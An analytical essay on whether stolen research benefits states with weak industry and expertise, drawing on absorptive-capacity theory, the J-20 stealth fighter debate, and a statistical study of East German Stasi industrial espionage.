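# Whether stolen research helps states that lack the expertise and industry to use it

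## What a state steals and what it needs to use it

Technological espionage is a state's theft of research, designs or other technical information, usually to build a weapon, a medicine or an industrial product sooner or more cheaply than it could on its own. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) starts its short history of the practice with the monks who took the secret of silk making out of China in the sixth century. Western governments now accuse Russia, Iran and North Korea, among other states, of such theft. In many of the fields concerned, these three have less industry and fewer specialists than the countries they steal from. A stolen document may therefore be worth much less to them than it was to its owner, though how much less is disputed.

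North Korea's attempts on vaccine makers during the COVID-19 pandemic show why the dispute is hard to settle. In November 2020 Microsoft revealed that North Korean and Russian hackers had targeted seven prominent companies working on vaccines and treatments, according to The Week's *North Korea reportedly tried to steal COVID-19 vaccine technology from Pfizer*. Suspected North Korean hackers tried to break into at least nine healthcare firms that year, including Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca, according to Reuters' *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine know-how*. In February 2021 a South Korean lawmaker said, after a closed briefing by the country's intelligence service, that Pfizer was also a target. The service confirmed an attempt to steal vaccine technology but denied having named any company, according to the Associated Press' *S. Korea spy agency* (2021). It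 is unclear whether the alleged Pfizer operation succeeded, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Pfizer vaccine data* (2021).

No proven North Korean vaccine followed, but that doesn't show that theft does nothing for a country without a modern vaccine industry. The hackers may have stolen nothing, in which case the episode doesn't test the claim. They may have got files that nobody in Pyongyang could use. Or they may never have been after a vaccine, since health experts cited by Reuters in *North Korean hackers tried to steal Pfizer vaccine data* thought they might be more interested in selling the data.

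### Knowledge, skill and equipment

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can easily write down, such as the genetic sequence behind a vaccine, an engineering drawing or a table of test results. A thief can copy it as a file. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey. A technician who has grown cells in large steel tanks for years can often tell from small signs that a batch is going wrong. A newcomer who keeps to the temperature and acidity given in the manual may still lose the batch.

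Countries that wanted the skill as well as the papers have usually sought out the people who had it. Kao and Tadepalli mention the German chemists whom American firms hired in the nineteenth century, and the hundreds of German scientists whom the United States recruited after the Second World War. Japanese and South Korean firms caught up between the 1950s and the 1990s partly through "know-how" contracts. Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) write in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* that these contracts gave the buyer blueprints, exchanges of personnel and access to the seller's manufacturing capabilities. A hacker who breaks into the same seller's network gets the blueprints, and perhaps a lot of correspondence about them, but cannot ask the seller's staff questions.

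In *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development*, Cheung (2014) judges that China's industrial espionage seems to have had only a limited and episodic effect on its defence technology until about 1990. After the Soviet Union collapsed, China gained access to former Soviet defence plants and their scientists and engineers, which may have moved parts of its arms industry forward by a generation or more. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that access, because Cheung attributes the poor earlier results to China's economic and technological isolation, which was ending at about the same time.

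Skill is still not enough without complementary inputs, which are the materials, machines, plants, suppliers and trained staff needed to turn a design into a product. Chinese companies built the fuselage and other less advanced parts of China's C919 airliner, while Western companies supplied the engines and avionics that China lacked. A full set of engine drawings would not by itself have let China build the engines, because its companies would still have had to make the alloys, machine the blades to very fine tolerances and test the engines until they were reliable.

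The term for what a recipient contributes, absorptive capacity, comes from business research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Their evidence starts with individuals, such as students who find calculus easier once they have mastered algebra. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who met LISP as their first language, in part because they better understood the concepts behind it.

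A firm's research therefore produces new results and also trains people who can make sense of other people's results. A firm cannot easily buy that ability at short notice, because newly hired specialists take a considerable time to fit in, and much of what they must learn about the firm's routines is tacit. Cohen and Levinthal also describe a trap they call "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise important developments when they appear. Catching up grows more expensive the longer the firm waits, so further delay comes to look reasonable.

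Cheung and colleagues apply absorptive capacity to whole countries, and most of the idea still holds. Lockout applies less well because it works largely through incentives. A firm stays out of a field because getting back in is no longer profitable, but a government that believes its survival depends on a missile will pay the higher cost anyway, though it still has to find the skilled people.

### How a stolen file loses its value

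In *From Exploitation to Innovation*, Lindsay and Cheung (2015) divide the path from theft to working product into three steps: acquisition, absorption and application. They developed the framework to assess Chinese cyber espionage, and they mainly argue that inefficiencies at any step can erode the value of stolen data. These losses compound. If, purely for illustration, half of all stolen files survived each step, one in eight would end up in a product.

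Acquisition is complete only when the information reaches the people who want it. A technical director at the American paint company Valspar copied trade secrets to a thumb drive, intending to take them to a new job at a competitor's Shanghai office, but police arrested him before he could deliver them. Perhaps a more common problem is that the thief takes an old version, or the drawings without the tolerances. To avoid that, someone on the thief's side has to know what a complete set would include. Little is known about how Chinese engineers pass requests for information to the collectors, but Cheung expects each request to go up the chain of command of the organisation that makes it, with the defence industry and the military using separate chains.

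During absorption, people have to find the useful files, translate them and understand them. Jon Lindsay, in the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015), names two obstacles: information overload and bureaucratic compartmentalisation. Spies who steal in bulk give analysts more than they can process, and if access to the files is tightly restricted, the engineers who could use them may never see them. China built a large system for analysing foreign technical information, with around 400 centres and 50,000 staff according to a 2006 assessment that Cheung cites. Yet the vast majority of what those centres analyse comes from open sources, and the classified material probably reaches only the military ones. A country the size of North Korea could hardly staff a comparable system across every field its hackers steal from.

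Application is the step in which the state makes the product. Cheung borrows a distinction between potential absorptive capacity, the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge, and realised absorptive capacity, the ability to turn that knowledge into output. In 2014 he considered realised capacity a major bottleneck for China because its advanced manufacturing was underdeveloped. Lindsay thought absorption was hardest for the most sophisticated products, such as advanced fighter aircraft, and noted that China struggled to benefit even from foreign data it had obtained legally.

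These judgements are about China around 2014, and absorptive capacity changes. By 2019, Cheung and colleagues argued that foreign technology, together with the defence industry's improving ability to absorb it, had done more than anything else to revive Chinese arms making. They counted purchases and joint ventures as well as theft, so the credit does not go to espionage alone. Lindsay and Cheung also judge application by whether the product can compete with rivals, which will have improved in the meantime. That is the right test for an airliner, but a missile that only has to reach the next country, or a vaccine for a population that has no other, can be a decade behind and still serve its purpose.

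### What the thief still has to add

What the thief took matters as much as who the thief is. *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft*, by Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond, modeled the long-run damage from data theft and found that the type of data could change the outcome. The table sorts stolen goods by how much work the thief must still do to use them, from most to least.

| Stolen good | Example | What the thief must still add |
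|---|---|---|
| Idea | The news that a certain type of vaccine protects people | A design, a production process, a plant and trials |
| Design | Drawings of a rocket engine | Production methods, materials, machine tools and testing |
| Process recipe | Instructions for growing and purifying a vaccine | Ingredients, equipment and practised staff |
| Physical specimen | A captured missile | Reverse engineering, then materials and manufacture |
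| Finished product that works when copied | A computer program | Something to run it on |

The order is rough, and recipe and specimen can swap places. A specimen proves that the design works, and engineers can measure it, take it apart and test their own copies against it. But it may reveal very little about how it was made. Anyone can measure a turbine blade's shape, but the heat treatment that keeps it from cracking is much harder to work out from the metal. A living specimen, however, reproduces, so a thief who can keep a stolen strain of yeast alive will soon have as much of it as they want.

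Model weights and algorithmic insights, two goods from the AI industry, belong in different rows of the table. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They belong in the bottom row because they are enough to run the model, given suitable software and hardware. Algorithmic insights are techniques or know-how for building better or cheaper AI models, and they range over the upper rows. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), some fit into a few sentences of conversation, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. The paper also notes that a thief with a weight file has a usable capability at once, whereas a stolen training recipe is useful only to an actor with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

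Cohen and Levinthal (1990) described a limiting case in which a firm could assimilate outside knowledge without any specialised expertise, so its own research would make no difference to its absorptive capacity. In the industries they studied, this was a theoretical extreme. Whether a stolen weight file is such a case depends on what the thief wants to do with it. Getting a weapon or a profitable business out of a model's answers takes more than running the model. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that, in the long run, stopping the spread of dangerous AI depends less on controlling the models than on controlling what turns them into harms. On that view, a thief who can run a stolen model still needs complementary inputs to apply it.

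Items low in the table take little work for a thief to use, but they aren't necessarily very valuable. An insight that takes a year to put into practice can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while a stolen model stays the same unless someone develops it further.

### What counts as help

Judging whether theft helped a program means comparing what happened with what the program would have achieved, and when, without the theft. Nobody can observe that alternative, and people who skip this comparison tend to credit the theft with everything that came after.

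Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms, with China as the beneficiary in 80 percent. The harm to the victims is fairly clear. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by roughly 40 percent within five years, while firms that thieves had targeted without success showed no such fall. American exports in the affected sectors also dropped by 40 percent over a decade. Chinese exports in those sectors rose, but they also rose in sectors where the theft had failed, so much of the growth would have happened anyway. The study found no evidence that the thefts won Chinese exporters a larger share of the world market. Total world exports in the targeted sectors shrank by 10 percent, so at least part of what the victims lost did not go to other exporters.

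That is decent evidence that a victim's loss is a poor measure of a thief's gain, but weaker evidence that the thieves gained nothing, because export figures leave out sales inside China and weapons China keeps for itself. The method also works by comparing many cases, including failures, so it can't be applied to a single vaccine or missile program. There, a historian has to work out how far the program had come before the theft, what was holding it up, and whether the stolen material helped with that problem.

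But a program's failure does not prove that the theft was useless, since the program may have failed sooner, or at greater cost, without it. In a 1985 assessment that Cheung and colleagues summarise, the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology saved Soviet weapons projects up to two years of research and development at an advanced stage and up to five years at an early one. It added that the Soviet Union could move the resources it saved to other military research. These figures are upper limits from an adversary's estimate, but they describe a gain that would not be visible from whether any one weapon succeeded.

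A state can benefit from stolen research without making a product from it. Records of a rival's failed experiments can help a laboratory avoid repeating them. An air force that learns the frequencies of an enemy fighter's radar can start working out how to jam it, even if its own country could not build the fighter. A state can also sell what it steals, as the health experts suspected in the North Korean case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that a thief unable to use an algorithmic insight might likewise pass it to a better-equipped buyer. Such a sale would help another country's program.

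Theft can also leave a program worse off. Industrial espionage competes with a country's own research, as a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money points out, and Soviet acquisitions during the Cold War often led to technical dead ends rather than sustained progress. Lindsay and Cheung similarly worried that relying too much on stolen technology might make it harder for China to become a leading industrial power. Engineers who spend five years copying a foreign machine they cannot quite reproduce lose time they could have used to finish a simpler one.

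## Theoretical reasons why theft saves much time or little

A country that starts late can learn from what the pioneers did. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that poor European countries could industrialise quickly by borrowing modern technology instead of inventing it. Scholars call this the "advantage of backwardness".

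Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, explain how imitation is supposed to give an advantage in developing weapons, though they argue that this advantage has mostly gone. An imitator avoids the innovator's research spending and mistakes, including projects that turn out to be technically impossible, and can spend the savings on improving the design. Much of the saving is in search, because an inventor tries many designs, most of which fail, without knowing whether any will work, whereas an imitator knows that at least one does. Theft should make the advantage larger, because a finished product shows only what worked, while stolen test records may also show what didn't.

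Gilli and Gilli ask why any state would pay for military innovation if it could wait and easily copy what others develop. This is a good question, but it doesn't settle much about how easy copying is, because a state that waits is also weaker in the meantime.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, provided the best-known evidence that copying is not easy. In the early 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a fairly cheap gas laser that Canadian defence scientists had recently made public. The builders were physicists who could easily read the published papers, but Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no laboratory had got the laser to work from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one, and some failed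 despite such contact.

According to Collins's later account, one difficulty was that the wires between the capacitors and the electrodes had to be short. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser could get this right without knowing it mattered, but builders who worked from a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi later extended this kind of argument to nuclear weapons.

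Collins studied only a handful of laboratories over a short period, so his result doesn't mean that they would never have succeeded by themselves. People can rediscover tacit knowledge by trial and error, and what matters to a thief is how long that takes. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has noticed it yet. Once someone knows that the wires must be short, they can pass it on in a single sentence. A hacker who copies a laboratory's notebooks and internal messages would have more to read than Collins's physicists did, and may well find that sentence, which the published papers left out.

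### Why complexity may make copying harder

Gilli and Gilli accept that latecomers once caught up cheaply. The Japanese navy sailed mostly British-built warships in 1905, and by 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. They argue that latecomers can no longer catch up so cheaply because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

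Adding parts causes trouble mainly because parts affect one another. For example, 300 parts form about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts form about 45 billion. The parts in most pairs never come near each other, so the number of possible conflicts is much smaller, but it still grows much faster than the number of parts. Small errors in the parts also matter more than they used to. A stealth aircraft's shape and coating make it hard for radar to detect, but three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect.

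On this account, imitation is worthwhile only if the imitator can build the industry it needs at low cost and if the innovator's knowledge is easy to transfer. A century ago the first condition was fairly easy to meet. Factories used the same machine tools and skills for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering that business. Arms makers now depend on equipment that civilian firms do not own or need. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

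Knowledge is also harder to transfer now, because it is spread over many more people. A team of fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. One defector from a project of that size could bring only a small part of what the team knows.

Even the original owner can lose this knowledge. The United States failed repeatedly, in the 1990s and again in 2005, to remake Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish its nuclear warheads. Almost all the staff who had made it in the 1980s had left, and few records of the process existed. Success took ten years and more than $90 million, and it is unclear how much a full set of documents would have helped. The F-22 stealth fighter is a clearer example because the United States already had the drawings. It stopped making the plane in 2011 and would have needed a production line to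 make more. A study that the Air Force commissioned in 2017 put the cost of restarting production at $10 billion.

### The Dreadnought and the J-20

Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two rising powers that tried to match the leading weapon of their day. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906, combined a battery of big guns with steam turbines and made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led its navy, had obstructed work on turbines because he feared that costlier ships would lose him political support. Germany still produced its equivalent within three to five years. Its turbines were as good as Britain's by 1910–11, and six inches of armour from the German firm Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches from a British competitor. When the fleets met at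 Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells hit their targets, against 2.3 percent of German ones.

China had much more foreign help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organisations, and built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, with Russian experts training its workers.

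The J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judge it clearly inferior. Its sides, rear and canards (the small wings ahead of the main ones) are too visible to radar. With its engines, it could not fly faster than sound without using afterburners, which burn a lot of fuel. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but in 2015 the engine it was developing for the J-20 exploded in a ground test.

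This is good evidence that a modern fighter is harder to copy than a battleship was, but much weaker evidence about how much theft helps. Germany had little access to British know-how and mostly ignored the little it had, so it caught up through its own industry, with hardly any help from espionage. The Dreadnought may also have been unusually easy to match. The Diplomat (2015) describes it as an "architectural" innovation, one that combines existing technologies in a new way. A rival with good gunmakers and steelworks needed little more than the idea, which anyone could get by looking at the ship.

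The Chinese thefts also came too late to spare China most of the early design work. China began work on the fighter in the late 1990s and was testing it by 2010. By the time of the first known break-in, the project was about a decade old and its engineers had probably settled much of the layout. The stolen files could still have helped them with coatings, sensors or software.

Gilli and Gilli also point out that the F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years. This doesn't show that copying saved no time, because the proper comparison is with how long China would have taken without the American data. Its engineers started with experience only of Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, and alone they might have needed thirty years. The price of each aircraft is also a poor measure of what the theft saved in development, because it depends on wages, production numbers and quality. The article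 quotes estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, which makes the Chinese aircraft 16 to 30 percent cheaper (the article says 14 to 20).

Gilli and Gilli's article says that rising powers cannot catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, which leaves room for a smaller saving. The Belfer Center's less careful summary states that imitation "no longer saves time or money". Mauro Gilli also told Franz-Stefan Gady, in an interview for The Diplomat, that having foreign designs is much better than not having them.

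### Replies to the complexity argument

The political scientist Robert Farley took the argument seriously in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019). He wrote that if it was right, scholars would have to give up the assumption that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. He also objected that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else.

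*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, in The Diplomat, replied that stealth had spread remarkably slowly. A Soviet physicist published a scientific explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors have published technical work on stealth since the 1980s. Even so, no other country had fielded an equal of the F-22 or the American B-2 stealth bomber. The article added that a second-best stealth aircraft might be worth little, since it has to hide from the enemy's best radar and very small defects can give it away. This argument is convincing for a J-20 that has to fight an F-22, but less so for a J-20 that faces one of the many air forces without stealth fighters.

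*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the debate in International Security, which had published the original article. Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that military technology might become more "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Gilli and Gilli had cited both claims as examples of the view they were disputing. They answer the point about commercial products by arguing that stealth and data fusion often have no civilian use, so a strong civilian industry doesn't prepare a country to make them.

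They told Gady that the most common objection they heard was that a state with enough political will can succeed. Mauro Gilli replied that experience takes a long time to build, however badly a government wants the result, and cited China, which had been working on engines since the 1980s. This seems right about engines, though China did have the will to keep funding the work through decades of failure.

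### Chinese fighters and engines since 2019

Later evidence supports the thesis on engines but on little else. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021) notes that China's J-10 entered service 27 years after the comparable American F-16, but the J-20 only 12 years after the F-22. Cliff thought the J-20 was inferior only in its engines. He wrote that its radar was reputed to be comparable to the F-22's, whereas Gilli and Gilli had inferred from problems with the flight software that Chinese electronics must be lagging too.

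Cliff reported a forecast that the WS-15, the engine China was developing to give the J-20 its full performance, would enter service around 2025. Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that when the upgraded J-20A flew at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026, the two aircraft that observers could identify still had engines from the older WS-10 series. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, but it is unclear how many aircraft in service have them. Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that China may consider the latest WS-10s good enough. The latest WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, and the WS-15 is meant to produce 40,000.

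China's fighter engines are only good enough, but that is still a large improvement. At the 2018 Zhuhai show, three of the four J-20s flew with Russian engines, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable. China now builds J-20s with Chinese engines, and the fleet is growing quickly. Gilli and Gilli also cited the weak engines and fatal crashes of the J-15, a carrier fighter. Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) reports that China is about to show a version, the J-15T, with new engines in place of the Russian ones.

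Chinese commentators claim more than this. *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) reports that one of them told the state-run Global Times that the J-20 marks the air force's move from following the leading powers to taking the lead, but it gives no performance figures to support the claim. The J-36 is a better sign of independence, because engineers who had only learned to copy the F-22 would struggle to produce it. China is still testing and refining this heavy stealth jet, according to *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights* (Trevithick, 2026).

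American officials have underestimated China's progress before. When the J-20 began taxi tests, Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted a US official named Dorsett, who admitted to being "pretty consistent in underestimating" how soon new Chinese weapons would be ready.

Gilli and Gilli were right that the most demanding engine would take a very long time, but China did not remain stuck, as a reader in 2019 might have concluded. The shrinking gap doesn't show whether theft helped, because China could have narrowed it without stolen data by training more engineers and spending more money.

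### When a stolen design shortens a project

The two sides of this debate mostly argue about how much work a stolen design saves, which is a separate question from whether the project finishes sooner. In a hypothetical project, designing the product takes two years, learning to make it work takes another two, and building the plant takes three. If each task has to wait for the one before, the project takes seven years, or five if the design is stolen.

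Now suppose that the plant takes five years to build and that the thief can start on it at once, because its engineers already know roughly what kind of plant they will need. Design and learning together take four years. The project takes five years with or without the theft, because the designers finish before the builders either way.

| Arrangement | Years without theft | Years with a stolen design | Years saved |
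|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year plant, built after design and learning | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Three-year plant, built alongside them | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Five-year plant, built alongside them | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets a project's finishing date. If a project needs *D* years of design, *L* years of learning and *P* years to build the plant, and the plant goes up alongside the other work, the project takes *D* + *L* or *P* years, whichever is longer. A theft that removes *s* years of design saves nothing if *P* is already the longer. Otherwise it saves *s* or *D* + *L* − *P* years, whichever is smaller. In the middle row of the table, the theft removes two years of design but brings the finishing date forward by only one, because the plant then becomes the bottleneck and stealing a better design would not bring the date any further forward.

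Theft speeds up a project only if it shortens the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, and only until another chain becomes the longest. The quality of the stolen material is therefore an unreliable guide to its value. A country waiting for a factory gains no time from a perfect set of drawings, though they may still save designers' wages or free the designers for other projects. A dull list of the factory's machines could save years if it lets construction start sooner.

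The example also assumes that learning takes two years whether or not the design is stolen, which favors the thief. People learn much about a product by designing it, including why they rejected the alternatives. If engineers who skip that work need three years instead of two to make the product run, the theft in the first row saves one year, not two. Collins's physicists faced a similar delay when they started from other people's papers.

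### Other people's failures and other people's mistakes

Stolen records of what failed elsewhere can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that one of ten alloys will work, that nobody knows which, and that each test takes three months. A laboratory that tests them one at a time needs 5.5 tests on average. If stolen records rule out four of the alloys, the average falls to 3.5, which saves six months. A laboratory that tests all ten at once would save money but no time. The records can also mislead. A process may have failed because the owner's technicians did it badly, just as laboratories Collins studied failed with a laser that worked elsewhere. A thief who trusts the record will then reject a process that works.

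Errors in stolen designs can reduce or cancel the time that theft saves. Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may be outdated or incomplete, or may contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sound design saves two years, but a serious hidden fault adds three years of work, turning that saving into a one-year loss. If one stolen design in four has such a fault, the average saving falls from two years to one and a quarter. If two in three do, the average saving is zero. The time lost to a fault depends on the thief's expertise, since experienced engineers may spot it in a week, while a weak team may assume for years that the mistake is its own.

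### What later evidence should show

If these arguments are right, capable states should gain more than weak ones from the same stolen file, because they understand it sooner, find its errors and are more likely to have the industrial plant to use it. But a state that could soon have done the work itself has less time to save. The largest gains may therefore go to countries that are competent but behind, such as China in the 2000s, rather than to those that most need help.

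Theft should also help more with simpler products. If a weak state quickly turned stolen files into a working fighter engine with no outside help, that would be strong evidence against Gilli and Gilli's argument, while a copied short-range rocket would be only weak evidence. They also cite a case in which a capable imitator struggled. Japan was a world leader in high technology when it developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16, and it had cooperated with the United States on weapons production for decades. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to make.

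Theft should help most when people or hardware come with it. Accurate milling machines would have made the stolen propeller data far more useful to the Soviet Union, and a visit from someone with a working laser did more for the physicists Collins studied than another paper. According to 2014 testimony in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, published by the USCC, a US congressional commission, foreign investment taught Chinese aircraft companies to build to global standards, down to the quality of their welds. A single experienced engineer could transform a small rocket program, but one recruit is unlikely to be enough for the most complex weapons. A country that wanted to copy the F-35 would need hundreds of experienced engineers from many specialities.

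## Measured effects of espionage in the Soviet bloc

The best statistical evidence on what a state gains by stealing technology comes from East Germany, whose spy service left behind a catalogue of what it stole. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the catalogue to compare industries that received a lot of stolen information with industries that received little. It estimates that, without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War.

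Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output not explained by how much labour and capital it uses. If two factories have the same machines and number of workers, but one produces 20 percent more, its total factor productivity is 20 percent higher. Better technology raises it, but so do better management and a steadier supply of parts.

The 13.3 percent is a share of the ratio of East German to West German productivity, so the gain is smaller than it may sound. If East German industry was 30 percent as productive as West German industry, it would have been 26 percent as productive without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the gain as about 15 percent, which is the same result measured from the level without spying.

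### From keywords to industries

Between 1968 and 1989, informants in the West sent 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information to the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Stasi specialists recorded each item's arrival date and sender and described its subject, typically in about five keywords. They then passed the material to state companies and research institutes that might want it.

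Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. One item in their appendix had keywords including "microelectronics" and "crystal growing", so it counted towards both electronics and chemicals. Another, about a bucket-wheel excavator, counted towards no industry because its keywords were too rare. About a fifth of the items dropped out, leaving 151,627. Roughly two-thirds of those concerned office machines, computers and electronics.

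### The estimate

The study then tested whether an industry's gap with West Germany shrank more after the industry had received more stolen information. In simplified notation, the equation is:

Δ*G* = *ρS* + *ηP* − *θG* + *λ* + *π* + *ε*

*G* is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity in one industry, and Δ*G* is the change in that gap over the next three years. *S* is the number of stolen items the industry received over the previous three years, per million euros of its output. *P* is the difference between the two countries' patent applications, also relative to output, and stands in for their own research. The equation includes the starting gap *G* because industries that are far behind tend to catch up anyway. *λ* accounts for whatever is constant about an industry, *π* accounts for whatever affected all industries in the same year, and *ε* is the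 unexplained remainder.

If theft helps, *ρ* should be negative. The published estimate is −0.052, so one more stolen item per million euros of output was associated with a productivity gap about 5 percent smaller three years later. One item is a big difference for most industries. Food and mining each received about 0.2 items per million euros, though electronics received 5.3. According to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a commentary from an American think tank, an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points.

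Dividing by output can make an industry's recovery from a bad year look like a benefit of theft, because a bad year lowers output, which raises *S* and lowers measured productivity at the same time. This is probably not the main explanation, since the estimate shrank only to −0.041 when Glitz and Meyersson divided by output from three years earlier. But when they used stolen items per worker, or just the number of items, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They divided by output because their theory assumes that each item adds a fixed amount of output. That assumption isn't obviously right, because ten plants can use a stolen recipe as easily as one.

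### Did theft narrow the gaps?

The Stasi may have sent spies into industries that planners already expected to catch up, which would make espionage look more effective than it was. It may instead have concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind, which would make espionage look less effective. A burst of invention in the West would also lead to an underestimate, because it would have widened the gap while giving informants more to steal.

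In a working-paper version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) looked for changes in the flow of information that the Stasi had not chosen. An engineer who spied from inside a West German company could not easily move to a different industry, so Glitz and Meyersson used the positions of informants already active in 1970 to predict later thefts in each industry. In a second test, they used cases in which productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired, lost their jobs or feared arrest. The industry then received less information for reasons that probably had nothing to do with its prospects.

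Both methods gave larger effects in the published version, −0.072 and −0.120, which would make sense if the Stasi tended to target struggling industries. These two estimates are also less certain than the main estimate. Ordinary margins of error can be misleading with only 16 industries, so the appendix adds a stricter test. On this test, if theft had no effect, a result as strong as the main estimate would occur about 1 percent of the time, and results as strong as the other two about 15 percent of the time.

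The working paper also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information. As a group, these countries did not gain on West Germany in industries where East German spies were more active. This makes it less likely that the main result merely reflects slow periods in West German industry.

### Which thefts paid off

A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain, so the number of documents a spy agency collects is a poor measure of their value.

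The gains were also larger in industries that were less far behind West Germany's technology. Absorptive capacity would explain this well, since engineers whose plant is only slightly out of date can probably copy a newer one with the skills and equipment they already have.

Other explanations are possible. According to the appendix's figures, the industries nearest the frontier included food, mining, petroleum and utilities. These used fairly mature technology, which may be easier to copy regardless of the copier's skill. They also received far fewer stolen items for their size than electronics did. If the first few documents in a field are the most useful, these industries would show a larger gain per item even with no advantage in skill. The Western embargo, which targeted advanced technology, may also have made it harder for electronics firms than for food companies to buy the machines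 that a stolen process required. The finding supports absorptive capacity, but it cannot separate the effect of skill from these other differences.

Espionage also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents relative to their output. The historian Kristie Macrakis had argued that the spying ultimately failed because money went into stealing technology and the secrecy around it hampered scientists. Glitz and Meyersson accept that research suffered but find that productivity still rose on balance, at least up to 1989.

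### The one-megabit chip

According to Macrakis, East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, including the IBM 360. In 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. Advanced memory chips were much harder to copy, because their makers have to print layers of extremely fine patterns on silicon with almost no dust or error.

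East Germany's Politburo decided in February 1986 to develop a one-megabit chip, which could store about a million binary digits, according to the German weekly Jungle World. That November, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, which had a Stasi branch office on its premises, asked the Stasi for samples of such a chip and documents about it. Engineers presented a working chip, the U61000, to the East German leader Erich Honecker at a ceremony on 12 September 1988, according to the DDR Museum's *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*.

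It is unclear how much of this chip came from stolen designs. Macrakis lists deliveries from Stasi informants in May and June 1988 and another on 3 September, nine days before the ceremony. These came too late to shape most of the design, though they may have helped with manufacturing. *Out of Sight*, a study of the Stasi agent Gerhardt Ronneberger, credits him with obtaining chip and microprocessor designs from the Japanese company Toshiba. Carl Zeiss Jena and a Dresden firm developed and built electron-beam writers, coating systems and ion etchers specially to make the chips.

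East Germany had working samples of a one-megabit chip in 1988 and began a pilot series in 1989, but never reached mass production before the state collapsed. Japanese companies were already selling one-megabit chips in large numbers by 1987, at least two years before East Germany's pilot series. Gerhard Schürer, who headed the State Planning Commission, told the Politburo in October 1989 that East German microelectronics cost several times as much as foreign products and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies.

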